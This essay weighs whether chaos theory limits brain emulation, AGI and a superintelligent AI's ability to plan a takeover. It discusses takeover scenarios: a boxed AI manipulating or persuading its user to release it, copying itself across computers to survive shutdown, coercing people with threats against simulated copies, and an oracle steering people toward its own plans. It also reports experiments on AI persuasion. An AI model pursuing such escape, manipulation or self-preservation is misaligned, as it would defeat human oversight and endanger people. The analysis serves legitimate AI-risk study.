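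The fruit fly is a better test of coarse-graining. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain from its wiring diagram, giving every neuron the same crude rule: add up the inputs, let the total leak away, and fire at a threshold. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. If important behaviour depended on chaos inside each neuron, a model this crude should have failed. But feeding is a simple reflex, so the result doesn't show whether the same simplification would work for memory or planning.

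In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons. That November, a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation used wiring typical of mice, and by the end of the year nobody had copied the brain of a particular mouse, with its own habits and memories.

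### One person's future and human ability

An emulation whose neurons stop firing in step with the original brain's may still make the same decisions. Someone asked to add 17 and 25 will answer 42 whichever neurons fire first. In 2010 London and colleagues estimated that one extra pulse from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra pulses in the neurons it connects to. This is the kind of amplification that *Chaos in Humans* describes. But the team concluded that the cortex must rely mainly on average firing rates, which carry information that the exact timing of pulses can't. If so, the brain does its own coarse-graining, and tiny disturbances would matter mostly when a decision was nearly tied.

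AI Impacts accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable but suggests that an emulation might still predict a person's behaviour poorly. Weather records predict better than a detailed simulation after about ten days, and ordinary human intuition about people might similarly predict better than a brain simulation after a second. This comparison is less damaging to emulation than it looks, because a good weather model still produces plausible weather when it no longer matches the real weather. An emulation could likewise behave like the same person on a slightly different day, and running it many times, as in an ensemble forecast, would show which choices were likely. AI Impacts replies that the range of possible behaviour might be too wide to sample, or might itself change chaotically, but does not strongly claim that either is true.

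*Chaos in Humans* claims that "completely predicting or controlling" a human brain is impossible. This is probably true, but it depends heavily on the word "completely". Complete control would need corrections more than once a second, but merely influencing a decision would take far less.

A perfect emulation of a person would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do everything people can, so AGI is at most as hard as emulation. Heninger and Johnson argue that if emulation is harder than expected, people should give more weight to the possibility that AGI is extremely hard. The logic is sound, but it should change the views only of people who thought AGI was possible mainly because emulation was, since the difficulty of emulation doesn't make any other route to AGI harder.

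AI Impacts also makes a more ambitious argument, which would affect every route. It argues that chaos is so common in brains that evolution probably kept it for a reason, and that if some human abilities depend on chaos that amplifies quantum effects, an ordinary computer might never match them. The first step is doubtful, since coupled oscillators easily become chaotic whether or not the chaos is useful. In *Futility of Chaos*, on the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky and Grognor reject the general idea that chaos explains the brain's power.

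Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on the algorithms of the brain, argued more specifically under the original post that there must be some intelligible reason why people can do improbable things such as travel to the moon, presumably that their brains learn from regularities in the world. A program could work on the same principles. He argued that a random number generator could do anything useful in the program that chaos does in a brain, because chaos has no predictable benefits beyond those of randomness. Programmers do use randomness this way. The philosophy paper *Why Be Random?* gives the example of AlphaZero, a champion Go program that randomizes which moves it explores.

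The rabbits' olfactory bulb is a possible exception. If it stores smells as orbits within chaos, it uses the structure of the chaos as well as its unpredictability, and random numbers could not replace that structure. But a program can have that structure too. For example, the logistic map can be written in one line of code, and it contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits.

Heninger did not accept the reply. In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, a later and bolder statement, he argues that a complicated deterministic system with a simple random number generator attached can't model a human well. He says emulation on a classical computer seems impossible, and he calls AGI "extraordinarily difficult or impossible". In the comments, he compared neurons to the components of a quantum computer, which can run some algorithms that ordinary computers can only imitate with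 enormous amounts of computation. Byrnes agreed that neurons might have some such advantage but saw no reason to believe they do. He added that people knew which calculation was too slow on ordinary machines before anyone built a quantum computer, and that nobody has named an equivalent for brains.

AI developers have made a lot of progress without emulating a human brain. Jack Clark reports in his newsletter that in 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of its run. Heninger could answer that a proof is a well-specified task, and that his definition of AGI requires more than superhuman skill at all such tasks. He considers it especially hard for AI to choose its own goals, invent new kinds of options and respond well to completely novel situations. Chaos might contribute to these abilities in people, but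 none of the experiments in *Chaos in Humans* tested whether it does.

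## What chaos implies for AI takeover scenarios

AI Impacts applies the chaos argument to a story about an AI kept in a "box", where it can only talk to its user. The AI says something that slightly changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories (hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule) that could kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument "ridiculous" because the plan has to pass through a chaotic system at some point, and no intelligence can predict what that system will do.

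By the formula for the prediction horizon, if errors double every day, a plan that depends on events 100 days away needs starting measurements accurate to about 10^-30 of the largest tolerable error. The boxed AI can't get close to that accuracy, because it sees only what its user types, while its plan depends on the moods and movements of people it has never met. Its sentence may well change the course of events, but beyond the horizon the AI can't know in which direction, so the new tone of voice could delay the nanofactories.

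AI Impacts admits that it found no written example of the story and relied on "oral tradition in a community that doesn't value oral tradition". It also says that the story is "not a crux for many people", so few would change their minds about AI risk if they gave it up. Written scenarios tend to involve more ordinary projects. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) gives examples such as founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. People manage long projects without foreseeing every event because they check their progress and change course.

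### Exact plans and adaptive plans

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and each step needs somebody to react in a particular way. One AI predicts each reaction with 90 percent accuracy but has to fix the whole plan in advance. Its chance of success is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A second AI does no better than a coin toss at each attempt, but it sees the result and can try up to ten times before moving on. It fails a step only once in 1,024 cases, so its chance of completing all 50 is:

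(1 − 0.5^10)^50 ≈ 95 percent

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 2 percent chance of alerting people, who then shut the AI down. The second AI's chance of success falls to about 36 percent. An AI that can retry in the same way and also predicts reactions with 90 percent accuracy would succeed about 89 percent of the time. So good prediction still matters to an adaptive planner when people notice its mistakes and respond.

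Some plans don't need a forecast or a second attempt. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people deal with the weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes. A traveller who can't know whether it will rain next month can pack an umbrella. Similarly, an AI could copy itself to many computers so that no single shutdown would stop it, or put off a decision until the relevant events were close enough to predict.

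AI Impacts also makes a point in the critics' favor, that any planner has a reason to make the world less chaotic because plans are easier to make in a predictable world. It mentions the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. An AI with some control over its surroundings might simplify them too, and its forecasts would then improve as its power grew.

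### Headroom and chief executives

A more serious argument in the series is that a superintelligence would have only a small advantage over people if they are already close to the limit of the skills a takeover requires, perhaps with help from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). Chaos theory can prove that some of these limits are low. AI Impacts hopes it might also show how much each increase in intelligence improves these skills, which would matter in a contest with an AI only slightly smarter than people.

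AI Impacts attaches three caveats to this argument:

- Many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether and when they are chaotic.
- Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, as city planners try to do when they keep traffic flowing smoothly.
- An agent can sometimes control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs.

Whether chaos limits planning also depends on its time scale. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle might be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so this chaos wouldn't affect anyone's plans. AI Impacts concludes that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic. To show that chaos prevents a takeover, someone would have to find a system that is unpredictable in this stricter sense and that every route to a takeover depends on, and the series doesn't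 identify one.

Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, had reached a more reassuring conclusion the year before. They expect AI to far surpass people at short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, where someone can judge the product on its own merits. They argue that AI would have less of an advantage in long-term strategy, because beyond some horizon the world is too unpredictable for a sophisticated forecaster to do better than simple rules of thumb. They also argue that a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people who had short-term AIs working for them, not the unaided humans it is usually compared with. They liken this to a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

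Their evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later careers:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
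| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman think politicians and chief executives make decisions with longer horizons than the other groups, and point out that both score lower. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But doctors don't come close to that either, and few people would conclude that intelligence hardly matters in medicine. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests if larger companies need longer-range planning. And the table shows who gets each job, which depends on exams and connections as well as what the work demands.

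AI Impacts agrees with only part of this. It says a horizon should be measured by how chaotic the system is as well as by the calendar. It also denies that long-term decisions need less skill, since finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is hard. In its view, the benefit of each further increase in intelligence declines. Chief executives may also need charisma, and if companies have to trade intelligence against it, that would explain the Swedish scores equally well. AI Impacts therefore thinks people with narrow AI probably could not compete with a superintelligence. The gap may be smaller than people expect, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog added that their title implies no long-range strategy will work, when an AI needs only one that does.

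### Manipulation without a copy of the target

A boxed AI might escape by persuading someone to let it out. If it could emulate that person's brain, it could try thousands of messages on the copy and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this method fails if whole brain emulation is impossible. If people's exact responses are unpredictable, it also doubts that any strange image or text could reliably trigger a chosen reaction, as adversarial inputs do in neural networks. The limit on an AI's power to persuade may therefore be fairly low. AI Impacts suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another, but says it has not done so. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and compare the task to talking a dog out of a bone.

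One reader replied that people are easy to manipulate, and that plenty of ordinary people are already good at it. This is a strong reply, because a swindler doesn't need to know exactly what a victim will say next. He needs an approach that statistically works on enough people, and the chance to try something else when it fails.

Recent experiments support the reply, though they also show limits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition. They chose the political topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and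 the AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. In a separate test, where people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems did this without emulating anyone. Their advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across the groups, persuasion closely tracked the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits AI Impacts' guess that the best possible message isn't much better than a good human one, although an AI outside the laboratory would have no reason to keep to human typing speed.

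The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore falls far short of the "precise, long-term control" that Heninger and Johnson had in mind. An AI that talked to the same person every day could renew the effect, much as a controller keeps correcting a chaotic system.

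Knowing a little about people can make them easier to persuade. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human opponents when it had a few facts about the other person, such as age and political affiliation. People can also be easy to steer when they care little about the outcome. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,012 participants in which 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book by chance. In the least effective condition 22 percent picked one, and in the most effective condition 61 percent did.

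AI Impacts also discusses a stranger kind of manipulation, in which an AI threatens to simulate many copies of its target and torture them unless the target obeys. The target gives in because they can't be sure they aren't one of the copies. AI Impacts objects that the copies would have to be very good. Chaos is less of an obstacle to this than to prediction, because a copy might still be unable to tell that it was a copy even if it soon stopped matching the original.

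### Forecasting and the human level

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also claimed that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that both tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They don't derive this from chaos theory, which couldn't establish how close people are to the ceiling, because a Lyapunov time shows only that one exists.

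AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the second half. It accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have placed the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and teams and software then improved on individuals.

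ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

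The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are competing with a statistical projection of how those forecasters would do now. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. At Metaculus, another forecasting platform, professional forecasters still led individual bots when *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed the evidence.

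Another analysis of the same benchmark gives some support to the idea of a low ceiling. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at questions for which ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, itself a kind of forecast. By August, 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than the price, and none had reliably done better. The price is hard to beat because it already combines the judgments of many people. The result suggests that forecasters have struggled to improve on a good public estimate, but it can't show whether a much more capable system would also fail.

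The other prediction, about persuasion, is harder to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, says that evidence is already falsifying it, citing suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are alarming, but they don't show whether a trained human persuader would have had less influence. The donation experiment doesn't settle the question either because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people often give to charity willingly.

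### Beating people instead of physics

Most of the critics accept that prediction has limits but deny that these limits protect anyone. One objected that intelligence exists to steer the world towards chosen outcomes, and that prediction is only one of its tools. Expert pinball play and the control of chaotic systems support this objection. The best answer is that steering requires regular measurements and some way to act on them, and that opponents can resist. A box that really kept an AI from seeing the results of its actions would therefore seriously handicap it.

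Heninger took the objection to mean that the limits matter more for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, than for an AI that acts. Another reader argued that they matter little for oracles either. The owner of a trustworthy oracle would ask it for a plan to solve a problem rather than a prediction of something unpredictable, and the oracle would look for a plan without unpredictable steps. An untrustworthy oracle could look for such a plan to serve its own purposes, then give answers that lead people to carry it out. In Heninger's defence, such a plan may not exist for every goal, and an oracle learns what happened only if somebody tells it, though people who ask for advice often do come back and describe what went wrong.

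A third criticism was that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* conflates omniscience, the subject of its title, with headroom, the subject of its opening, though an AI could have a huge advantage over people without knowing everything. The critic imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. Heninger and Johnson can reply that they explicitly grant ample headroom at many tasks, and that by Heninger's calculation even all 10 trillion would lose track of the pinball after 12 bounces. But a group of that size could do research, write software and build machines far faster than humanity can, which seems more useful for a takeover than predicting pinball.

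The objection most relevant to takeover is that an AI only needs to beat humans, and chaos limits how far ahead they can predict too. One commenter on the pinball essay argued that a player who never got tired or distracted would win almost every competition, even though the ball would be as chaotic as before.

The best answer came from a commenter who compared the contest to a game of Go in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. With enough of them, an average player can beat even a perfect opponent. Humanity has a similar head start because people control the factories, armies and laboratories. An AI trying to develop a new weapon would probably need to run a long series of experiments as well as calculations, and people might notice the experiments. Chaos strengthens this answer, because intelligence can't make up for a bad starting position when it adds little foresight. The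 commenter's opponent replied that people are giving up their advantage by connecting AI systems to as many tools as they can. If so, the size of that advantage depends on how much people choose to hand over, and chaos theory has no bearing on it.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that the case from chaos would also rule out human planning. Yet people have built cities and eradicated smallpox by finding the regular parts of the world and working with those. On this view, the question is whether people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. Anyone who thinks they have must explain why human science should continue to progress while a superintelligence would find little new. They must also rule out every way of avoiding or controlling chaotic systems.

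Heninger and Johnson have a fair reply to the first part. They claim only that intelligence loses much of its use beyond the prediction horizon, for people as well as for a superintelligence. People don't plan weddings around weather forecasts made six months earlier, for example. But this reply doesn't answer the question about undiscovered regularity, and the series doesn't estimate how much remains.
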